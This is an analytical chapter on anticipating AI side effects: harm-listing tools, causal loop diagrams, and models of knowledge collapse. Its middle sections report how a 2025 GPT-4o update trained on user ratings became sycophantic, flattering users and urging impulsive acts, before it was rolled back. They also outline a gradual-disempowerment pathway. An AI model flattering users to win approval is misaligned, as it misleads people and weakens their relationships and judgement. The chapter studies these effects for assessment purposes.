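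In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) see practical problems with workshop methods of this sort. Participants need some knowledge of the topic and have to meet as a team. What they envision also depends on their backgrounds, so a wheel drawn by five engineers will probably include a lot about software.

Teams can also organise the work with a written form. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in one of three well-known impact assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job applicants. The study concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, has the project team draft a list of harms and then invites stakeholders to add to it and point out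 gaps. For the tutor, those stakeholders should include pupils who tried it once and gave up, because the ratings contain nothing from them.

In scenario writing, people imagine one person's experience instead of listing harms in the abstract. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) gave this task to crowd workers and to GPT-3, a language model. They used five hypothetical systems that made yes-or-no decisions about hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating posts and flagging toxic language in employees' messages. For each system they built a grid with the people it could affect as rows and kinds of faulty behaviour, such as wrongly rejecting an applicant, as columns. They turned each cell into a short vignette, and respondents had to imagine being that person and explain how they might be harmed. Three crowd workers completed each vignette (98 people took part in total), and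 GPT-3 completed each one three times.

Buçinca and colleagues judged only 7% of the resulting 4,113 answers meaningless. They counted the different kinds of harm listed for each stakeholder. In the message-checking case, the crowd averaged 13.7 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 14.1 and the two together 19.2. In the hiring case, the figures were 11.1, 10.9 and 13.6. Some of the gain from combining the two probably comes from having six answers to each vignette instead of three. But the two sources also differed in emphasis. Overall, the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and the way systems represent groups of people, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities.

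The grid needs two changes to work for side effects. Its columns cover only errors, but the tutor could make pupils dependent on it without making any errors, so an assessor should add columns for successes, such as a session that earns five stars. The grid also did a poor job of separating slow effects from sudden ones. Responses to vignettes about repeated errors described much the same kinds of harm as responses to vignettes about a single error, perhaps because some pairs of vignettes differed only in whether they said "a post" or "posts". To make repeated use clearer, a vignette for the tutor could say that the pupil has used it every evening for three years.

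Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. The interviewees found stakeholders and harms they thought they would have missed. They disagreed about whether to read the generated list first or use it to check their own. They also warned that the list replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them, which is demanding.

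### Models trained on the news

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and so are the models in the next comparison, but it exposed a weakness worth testing for in newer ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news outlets in 30 countries. They used a language model to extract descriptions of AI systems and the negative impacts that the articles reported, and trained GPT-3 and a small open model, Mistral-7B, on these pairs. They then gave 514 fresh descriptions to the two news-trained models and to GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them to follow requests. Each model named one negative impact per description. The table gives the share of impacts in half of the study's ten categories:

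| Category | News sample | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, news-trained | Mistral-7B, news-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

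GPT-4 listed no effects involving AI-generated content or the safety of autonomous systems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct listed none involving AI-generated content or governance. The news-trained models covered all of these categories. Omitting AI-generated content would matter for the tutor, because that category includes essays that plagiarism software cannot detect. Both instruction-tuned models mentioned economic effects, such as lost jobs, far more often than the newspapers did.

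These percentages are based on small counts. For example, 1.9% is ten impacts out of 514, so GPT-4's zero could be partly chance. The governance gap is less likely to be chance, with about 37 impacts in the news sample and four from GPT-4. Each model gave only one answer per description, so a missing category might have appeared if the model had given more. The benchmark also favoured the news-trained models because it came from the same body of articles as their training data. These models covered a wider range of impacts, but 15% of GPT-3's answers and 9% of Mistral-7B's were not negative impacts. The instruction-tuned models made no such mistakes.

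News coverage also leaves out some effects. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, found that alienation and loss of agency, which researchers discuss, were missing from both the news categories and the output of the news-trained models. Loss of agency is a serious omission for a tutor that may leave pupils unable to start a problem alone. Allaham and colleagues also fear that people will think less for themselves if they assume a generated list is complete.

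An assessor who uses a current model can guard against these gaps with little effort by going through the categories and asking for several effects under each, rather than asking for one harm or for "the harms". If a category is empty, the assessor has a reason to ask again or to ask someone else.

### Archives of past harms

Pang and colleagues built BLIP, a website that uses a language model to summarise the undesirable consequences of technology from articles in four technology magazines. Nine computer scientists who worked on social media, virtual reality or voice assistants tried it. They first listed every undesirable consequence in their field that they could think of, an average of 6.11 each. They then added an average of 3.88 by searching the web and another 7.00 by browsing BLIP.

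Every participant used BLIP last, after they had used up the obvious ideas, so the order probably did not inflate its count. But participants could copy consequences from the page, so the count shows that the archive contained things they had not listed, not that it made them better at anticipating something new. There are signs that it helped with that too. One participant read that people rely on machines for tasks they can do themselves, and then recalled having changed how they spoke so that a voice assistant would understand them.

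In a second study, six doctoral students used BLIP on their own projects. They spent about 13 minutes with it and saved an average of 7.67 articles they considered relevant. One was adding users' preferences to a model and had seen no danger in doing so until an article suggested that too much personalisation could reduce creativity. Three said they would use BLIP on future projects, and the other three were neutral.

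Tang and colleagues' RiskLens takes a new product and ranks 2,034 past incidents and controversies involving AI by how relevant they are to it. GPT-4o, a language model, labels products and incidents on eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A smaller trained model then scores each incident against the product, adding a weight for every feature they share and another for how similar their descriptions are. A shared type of technology has the largest weight, 1.18, while shared users have a weight of 0.65. In this version, an incident's score would rise more for involving the same type of technology as the tutor than for involving children. After people had tried the system, Tang and colleagues added 13 more features, including which vulnerable groups an incident affected.

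GPT-4o chose the RiskLens recommendation over one ranked by text similarity alone in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. This is not surprising, because Tang and colleagues had trained the RiskLens ranking on relevance scores from GPT-4o, although one author's judgments also matched GPT-4o's in 86% of a sample of 50. In a separate study, 21 graduate students and researchers sketched how they would assess a product's risks before and after using RiskLens, and rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures. There was no control group, so a second hour of thinking without RiskLens might have improved the ratings as much. Neither test shows whether the recommended incidents resemble harms that the products later caused.

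Archives generally favour events that a reporter could write about. A chatbot that leaks pupils' messages will make the news, but pupils who gradually stop asking each other for help probably will not, so an assessor has to find that kind of effect some other way.

### Merging, ranking and cutting

Using all these sources could expand the tutor's list from ten candidates to several hundred. *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool for people prototyping AI applications, collected 895 different harms from 42 participants.

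Two entries are duplicates if the same people would change in the same way for the same reason. On the tutor's list, learning less from homework and failing to solve a problem alone a month later are arguably one effect, and the second is easier to check. Entries that share only a label should stay separate. Buçinca and colleagues counted damage to one doctor's reputation separately from damage to the profession's, because the consequences differ so much.

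Software can group a long list by similarity of wording, but the assessor should not keep only the largest groups. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated stories about harms, sorted them into ten clusters and sampled from the five smallest, where they expected to find the unusual stories.

The remaining effects can be ranked by likelihood and severity, which is how raters scored harms in *Farsight*. RiskLens adds urgency. The human rights proposal divides severity into how many people a harm reaches, how grave it is, and whether it can be put right. Two of the tutor's effects differ clearly on the last of these. A teacher who has lost track of what confuses the class can find out next week with a short quiz, but it would take years to undo a shared essay structure that has spread across many schools and that examiners have come to expect.

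Raters will disagree, and their individual ratings are worth keeping. In *Farsight*, three people rated the possibility that an email tool would leak data from other users' messages. On a four-point scale, they gave it 3, 1 and 2 for likelihood and 4, 4 and 2 for severity. The averages, 2 and 3.3, would not show that one rater found the leak likely and another found it very unlikely. Those two should talk before anyone cuts the entry, because one may know something about the system that the other does not.

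The list still has to be shortened until it can be investigated. Cutting the effects that lack a number would be a mistake, since the objective omits them precisely because they are hard to measure. A sensible rule is to keep, for each of the objective's limits, at least one effect that falls outside it, and to record why each of the others was removed. An effect dropped as unlikely can then be restored if the evidence changes.

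### How lists fail

Many entries are too vague to check. One *Farsight* entry is that AI can be "culturally blind", which may well be true but doesn't specify anything to measure. Models often write vague entries too. Allaham and Diakopoulos rated GPT-4's answers for detail and found that 79% could have explained more, although their prompt had asked for a single sentence. "The tutor harms critical thinking" can be checked once someone specifies which pupils will stop doing what, and compared with whom.

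The people an AI system affects often have no part in listing its effects. The computer scientists who tested BLIP listed consequences for other people, and most of those who tried RiskLens came from technical fields. The crowd workers in *AHA!*, all from North America, were mostly imagining harms. When asked whether an AI system had ever harmed them, only 15% of those who answered thought one had. Someone who pretends to be a rejected applicant may think of harms that an engineer would miss, but lacks a real applicant's knowledge of what happened after the rejection.

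Other lists are written only to fill in a required form. Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that had templates, training and a supportive governance team. Data scientists largely ignored the templates, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

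Researchers who see the need to consider the consequences of their work often fail to do so. Pang and colleagues cite interviews with 20 computer scientists who were eager to do this but lacked a good process for it. None of them was actively using the existing tools.

Nahar and colleagues tried to change this with better stories. In one, an invented employee called David is the only person who uses his building's accessibility lift. Because the lift is rarely used, a maintenance algorithm postpones its repairs in favour of busier lifts, until it breaks down with him inside. The objective measured use, and David's need for the lift was an omitted attribute. In a study with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI, those who read surprising and severe stories about their own kind of system spent ten times as long identifying harms, and found five times as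 many new categories of harm, as those who read ordinary stories.

The study measured effort and ideas during a session, but did not measure whether anyone later changed a product. The stories are also a poor guide to which effects are likely, because the researchers selected them for severity and rewrote them to be more surprising. A team can read them before starting its list, but should rank David's lift by the same tests as every other entry.

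## Tracing how an objective would produce an effect

One entry on the tutor's list was that pupils become surer of wrong answers because the tutor agreed with them. To test that entry, an assessor has to spell out the steps between a star rating and a pupil's confidence. Five questions bring most of the steps to light:

- What does the objective reward? High ratings at the end of a session.
- Which behaviour earns the reward? Agreeing with the pupil, if pupils dislike correction.
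- How do people respond? Pupils trust their wrong answers more and come back to the tutor.
- How do institutions respond? The company sees better ratings and keeps the design, schools renew their contracts, and an exam board may eventually notice worse scripts.
- Does the end of the pathway change its beginning? More sessions produce more ratings, and the company trains the next version on them.

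Each answer could turn out to be false. If pupils give more stars to a tutor that corrects them, the second step of the pathway is wrong and the entry can come off the list.

### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram is a drawing of a pathway, a technique from system dynamics, the field that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s. The assessor writes down quantities that can rise or fall and joins them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the first quantity makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that the rise makes it lower.

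Arrows that lead back to where they started form a feedback loop. If the loop has an even number of minus signs (or none), it is reinforcing and amplifies any change. With an odd number it is balancing and pushes back. For a chatbot tuned partly on user approval, the diagram has at least one loop of each kind:

- Reinforcing: agreement in answers → (+) users' ratings → (+) weight the company gives to ratings → (+) agreement in answers
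- Balancing: agreement in answers → (+) complaints about flattery → (−) weight the company gives to ratings → (+) agreement in answers

The signs do not settle which loop wins. Even a reinforcing loop can fade out. Suppose each trip round it returns a fraction g of the original change. As long as g is below 1, the total change is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g),

so with g = 0.5, one extra point of agreement ends up as two. With g at 1 or more, agreement keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Timing matters as well. If complaints take years to build up, the reinforcing loop has the field to itself in the meantime, and an assessor would mark that arrow with a delay.

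Each link needs a label describing the evidence for it, because people can easily draw links that have none. A link is *measured* if someone has tested it in the system concerned or a close copy. It is *supported* if evidence from a related setting points the same way, or if the people involved give a credible account of it. Otherwise it is *assumed*. The label describes only the evidence, so a measured link can still have a weak effect.

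### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users and flatter them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

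OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the evidence supports a link from user ratings to flattery but doesn't measure how much the ratings contributed.

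Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style.

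No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process. The A/B test could not substitute for a sycophancy test, because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve.

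OpenAI had to choose between trusting the positive numbers and heeding a few experts' unease, and it launched the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. In the tutor example's terms, the objective covered too short a period.

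Both accounts come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check what happened in training. Still, they describe each loop in the diagram operating once. Approval led to a release, and then visible flattery led to a reversal within days. The company also said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. These changes should make the balancing loop act faster.

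### What flattering answers do to people

The accounts describe the model and the company. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In cases where Reddit users had agreed that the person describing a quarrel was in the wrong, the models responded in that person's favor 51% of the time.

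Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table gives the difference between the flattering and the disapproving versions:

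| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Someone else's conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. Neither a warmer style nor telling people that a machine wrote the advice made a significant difference to the effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

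Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbot's instructions in a preprint with the same title. They told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore mean that flattery made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement.

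Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare flattery with a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view. In a test with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that the disapproving chatbot produced much of the gap they found.

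Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a chatbot every other day or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This is a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20), which researchers usually call small. They were also more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points, but they did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants were less satisfied because they now felt the chatbot understood them nearly as well as the people around them did.

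The evidence hardest to reconcile with the pathway comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared chatbot users with people who had no chat. The study gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings, and the two sides' choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The effect was weaker with a version told to be more flattering, but even that version did not push people further apart than no chat did.

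Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Their pathway was plausible, but it missed that agreeable answers also carried information, and that the information outweighed the agreement. The decisions were about money, fairness and policy and followed chats of a few minutes, so the result may not apply to someone who has just quarrelled with their sister. But it does show that an assessor who traces only the harmful effects of a behaviour can get the direction of the total effect wrong.

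Information helps less when the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence and selects that evidence to fit what the user already believes. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used an ordinary chatbot grew more confident (d = 0.24). Among those who instead saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among chatbot users.

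### Whether approval keeps rewarding flattery

The reinforcing loop depends on users preferring flattery. In the live chat, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher than the disapproving one's and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with a third expected by chance.

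*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) added the comparison that matters for training, which is with a model given no special instructions. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one model on questions where a user keeps pressing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. In two studies of about 200 people each, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The studies had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed a modest difference. Conlon and Schwardmann, with a much larger sample, found that people rated extra flattery as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary amount.

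These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then levels off or falls. Training on ratings would then push a blunt model towards flattery, but only until it reached that level. In the diagram, g would shrink as agreement rose. The GPT-4o update is a reason for caution about this explanation, because the users who tried it before launch seemed to like a version that was well above the usual level of agreement.

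Another reinforcing loop runs within a single conversation, without retraining. The user states a belief, the chatbot affirms it, and the user restates it more firmly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this with simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled into false beliefs much less often, but some still did.

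With the evidence in place, an assessor can label the links:

| Link | Sign | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on ratings → agreement | + | OpenAI's diagnosis of its own update | Supported |
| Agreement → ratings | +, then flat or falling | User studies, with one doubtful case in GPT-4o | Measured |
| Ratings → release | + | OpenAI's decision to launch | Supported |
| Agreement → feeling in the right | + | Cheng and colleagues | Measured only against a critical chatbot |
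| Agreement → satisfaction with other people | − | Ibrahim and colleagues, over three weeks | Measured, small |
| Feeling in the right → repaired relationships | − | Stated intentions and letters to the other person | Assumed |
| Agreement → complaints → correction | − | One rollback | Supported |

The assumed link matters most to the people concerned, but none of these experiments checked whether participants later made up with the person they had quarrelled with. A researcher could find out by messaging participants a month later.

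### How a pathway could reach catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how small changes could add up to a catastrophe without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states have tended to serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make things and pass them on. Each time AI takes over one of these roles, an institution has less reason to keep people content. These changes can also reinforce one another, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control.

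The argument does not depend on flattery, but flattery could contribute to it. One possible chain has five links:

1. Companies keep rewarding approval, so chatbots stay agreeable.
2. People take more of their personal and political questions to chatbots and fewer to each other.
3. They get worse at correcting one another and at organising around a shared complaint.
4. Governments and firms meet less resistance and hand more decisions to AI systems.
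5. Nobody reverses this while people still have the influence to do so.

There is evidence on only the first two links in this chain, and links 3 to 5 are assumed. The experiments give mixed results on link 1. The evidence on link 2 is the shift of 0.37 points in where people would turn for advice, with no change in the time they spent with others.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) provides a more formal template and applies it to six risks, including gradual loss of control. For each risk, it lists a hazard, an event and a consequence, then traces the steps to concrete harms in a flowchart. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The format suits that case because the release happens at a particular moment.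 The flattery chain has no such moment, so an assessor would have no event to record.

Chin deals with this partly by classifying risks along several dimensions. For risks with feedback loops, the paper recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for failures of control and feedback instead of a single broken part. It also separates first-order effects, such as mass unemployment, from the second-order effects they cause, such as political instability, and warns that people often neglect second-order effects. Links 3 and 4 are second-order effects. Writing down the links is useful even if the catastrophe never happens, because each link is a place to intervene. For example, a company could break link 1 by removing thumbs-up data from the reward.

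### The case against long chains

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answer in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that laws, professions and habits will have time to adjust because organisations will take decades to absorb AI fully. The sycophancy case gives them some support, since OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend in sycophancy across 54 other models from eight companies.

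But OpenAI reversed a change that users could see. People would not complain about a fall of 0.19 points in how satisfying they find their friends, and no company's dashboard would show it. Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for the reply itself, because institutions usually adapt when people complain, vote, strike or take their business elsewhere, and people would be losing these powers. The disagreement is largely about whether people would correct the process before it weakened their ability to do so.

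The other objection is arithmetical. Suppose an assessor gives each of the five links a probability of 0.7, an invented figure that most people would call "likely". If the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

A story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. Readers tend to miss this because each added detail makes the story more vivid, even though it also gives the story another way to be wrong.

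The figure of 0.17 holds only if the links are independent, and in a society they rarely are. If all five always held or failed together, the answer would be 0.7. If some of them ruled out others, it could be as low as zero. A shared cause is enough to move it a long way. Imagine a 50% chance that regulators are weak, in which case each link has a probability of 0.9, and a 50% chance that they are strong, in which case each has a probability of 0.5. Each link still comes to 0.7 on average, but the chain as a whole now comes to

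½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31.

Dependence between links can also lower the chain's probability. Suppose that once the first three links have held, the harm is obvious enough to alarm people, and the probability of each of the last two links drops to 0.4. The chain then has a probability of 0.7³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.05. People who disagree about whether institutions adapt are in effect disagreeing about which of these calculations is closer to the truth.

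An assessor should therefore estimate the probability of each link assuming the earlier ones held, since multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the links are independent. An assessor who leaves out that assumption will usually get too low an answer when the links share a cause. The assessor also partly chooses how many links there are. If they split a step with probability 0.7 in two, each half should get about 0.84. Giving both halves 0.7 would make the chain look less likely only because it was described in more detail.

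An outcome can be more likely than any one chain that leads to it. If four separate pathways led to the same loss of control and each had a probability of 0.17, the chance that at least one held would be about 0.5, again assuming independence. Real pathways share links, which lowers that figure, and research would be most useful on those shared links. Link 2, for example, appears in almost any story about people relying on AI instead of one another. A survey that followed the same chatbot users for several years and recorded whom they asked for advice would test that link for all of those stories at once.

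## Modelling changes in what people know and believe

Researchers model a pathway by replacing each arrow in its diagram with a rule and working out what the rules produce together. This lets an assessor estimate how large the effect at the end of the pathway could become and whether it would stop growing, which the diagram alone does not show. Models of epistemic effects range in scale from one robot and one person in a kitchen to whole societies.

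### One robot and one person

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend the idea of a side effect to knowledge and belief. An ordinary objective refers only to the state of the world, so nothing in it stops a robot from changing what people think. They describe three kinds of harmful change:

- False belief: a system states something untrue, or moves an object while its owner still believes it is in the old place.
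- Ignorance: a robot puts things where nobody knows to look.
- Harmful true belief: Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed. It is open, but there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant corrects him, he may go there and catch the disease.

Making a system truthful would therefore prevent only some of these harms.

Their remedy is to change what the robot maximises. The robot acts first and leaves, and then the human acts. The robot's altered reward is its own reward plus

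w × E[V(h, s)].

Here s is the state the robot leaves the world in, h is everything the human has seen by then, and V(h, s) is the reward the human can expect from that point. The human's actions depend on h, and the results of those actions depend on s. E is an average over the robot's guesses about what the human wants and will do. The weight w was 4.01 in the experiments.

In one experiment, the human cannot see that the kitchen floor is wet but can see a warning sign in the middle of the room. The robot's shortest path runs over the sign and knocks it down. The human then assumes the floor is dry, slips and loses 10 points. The robot loses 2 points if it goes round the sign, so a robot that counts only its own reward takes the short path. The altered reward gives the human's loss a weight of 4.01, which makes the penalty for the short path 10 × 4.01 = 40.1 points, compared with 2 for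 the detour, so the robot goes round. Any weight above 0.2 would have led to the same choice.

Klassen and colleagues compared this method with two others in five experiments. One robot had only its own reward. Another had the altered reward but assumed that the human could see everything, including the inside of closed cupboards. The table shows how many points the human lost because of what the robot did:

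| Experiment | Own reward only | Assumes the human sees everything | Considers what the human has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: human wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: human wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In A, B and C, the robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from another cupboard, cooks a meal, and then has to put everything away. Putting it all in the corner cupboard is quickest. Returning each item to its old place loses the robot 4 more points, but the human will look there first.

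The weight matters more in this case. The robot's model gives equal odds that the human wants the dishes or the utensils, so the human's expected loss is 3.5 points if the robot leaves everything in the corner. With a weight of 1, that loss is smaller than the 4 points the robot would lose by putting the items back, so the robot uses the corner. With a weight of 4.01, the human's loss counts as about 14 points, which is more than the robot's 4. Someone has to decide how much of the system's performance to give up to spare people one unit of trouble, and that can't be determined from the experiments.

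In E, the robot leaves a cupboard open. The human sees food inside and correctly believes it is there, but cannot tell that it has expired, so they eat it and fall ill. Closing the door would take the robot one step.

The robot that assumed people could see everything failed the wet-floor test because it modelled a human who did not need a sign, as Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a workshop version of the paper. A company makes the same error if it judges its tutoring chatbot by how an expert would understand the answers, because an expert would notice a doubtful step that a pupil has no way to see.

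Klassen and colleagues got these results in a tiny grid and wrote the possible human behaviours by hand. They suggest that a robot could instead sample aims the human might have, work out how a person with each aim would act, and estimate how well that person would do. Someone would still have to specify what the human can observe, which is easy for cupboard doors but much harder for a person who has been reading a feed for three years.

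The method also penalises a false belief only if it lowers the human's reward. Suppose a company tuned the tutor on star ratings plus a weighted estimate of how well each pupil would do alone in next month's exam. The tutor's score would fall if pupils could no longer start a problem without help, but not if they had absorbed a one-sided account of a disputed historical episode, unless the exam covered it. Klassen and colleagues list explicit models of people's beliefs as a problem for future research.

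### Who pays for rare knowledge

A method that protects each user separately can still miss a change across a population. If a million people ask the same question and get the same correct answer, none of them has a false belief, but together they may know less than if they had each consulted different sources.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models a decision much like choosing between a week in an archive and a two-paragraph AI summary. He represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. He calls the curve a metaphor and says he chose it because its mathematics is well understood.

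In each round, each of 25 people buys a full sample, buys an AI sample or does nothing. A full sample can come from anywhere in the distribution, while an AI sample is cheaper but comes only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. The latest 100 samples, from either source, make up public knowledge.

In the model, people earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth, and some gain more than others from the same discovery. Only those who expect high returns pay for rare knowledge. Their incentive grows as AI samples concentrate in the middle of the distribution, because a sample from the neglected tails then adds more. But nobody knows a sample's value in advance, so people estimate it from the value of recent ones. The cheaper the AI sample, the more valuable rare knowledge has to look before anyone pays for it.

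Peterson ran the model for 100 rounds, with a new generation every ten. He measured how far public knowledge ended up from the truth using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap:

| Price of an AI sample | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.) The narrowing was milder when people learned the value of each kind of sample faster, and quick learning could offset a fairly large discount.

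Public knowledge collapses in the model only when there are successive generations. Within a single generation, it loses its tails and then stops narrowing. But each new generation takes the public knowledge it inherits for the whole truth, and the AI's cut-off moves inward to match. In an extreme case where the truth is a normal curve and everyone buys only AI samples, the spread of public knowledge falls to 42% of its original width after one generation, 17% after two and 7% after three. The narrowing is slower in Peterson's simulation because some people keep paying for full samples.

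A generation could be a human one or a link in a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages edited with AI.

The model assumes that AI answers are narrow, so it cannot be evidence that they are. The default cut, at 0.75 standard deviations, is also severe because it leaves out more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. He did run a small check on real language models, asking Phi-2 and Llama2-13b 100 times each to list twenty languages. Italian came up 508 times and sign languages once, although about 72 million people use a sign language and about 68 million speak Italian.

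### When good answers erode shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find that the accuracy of an AI's answers can cause harm, whereas in Peterson's model the AI does harm because its answers are narrow.

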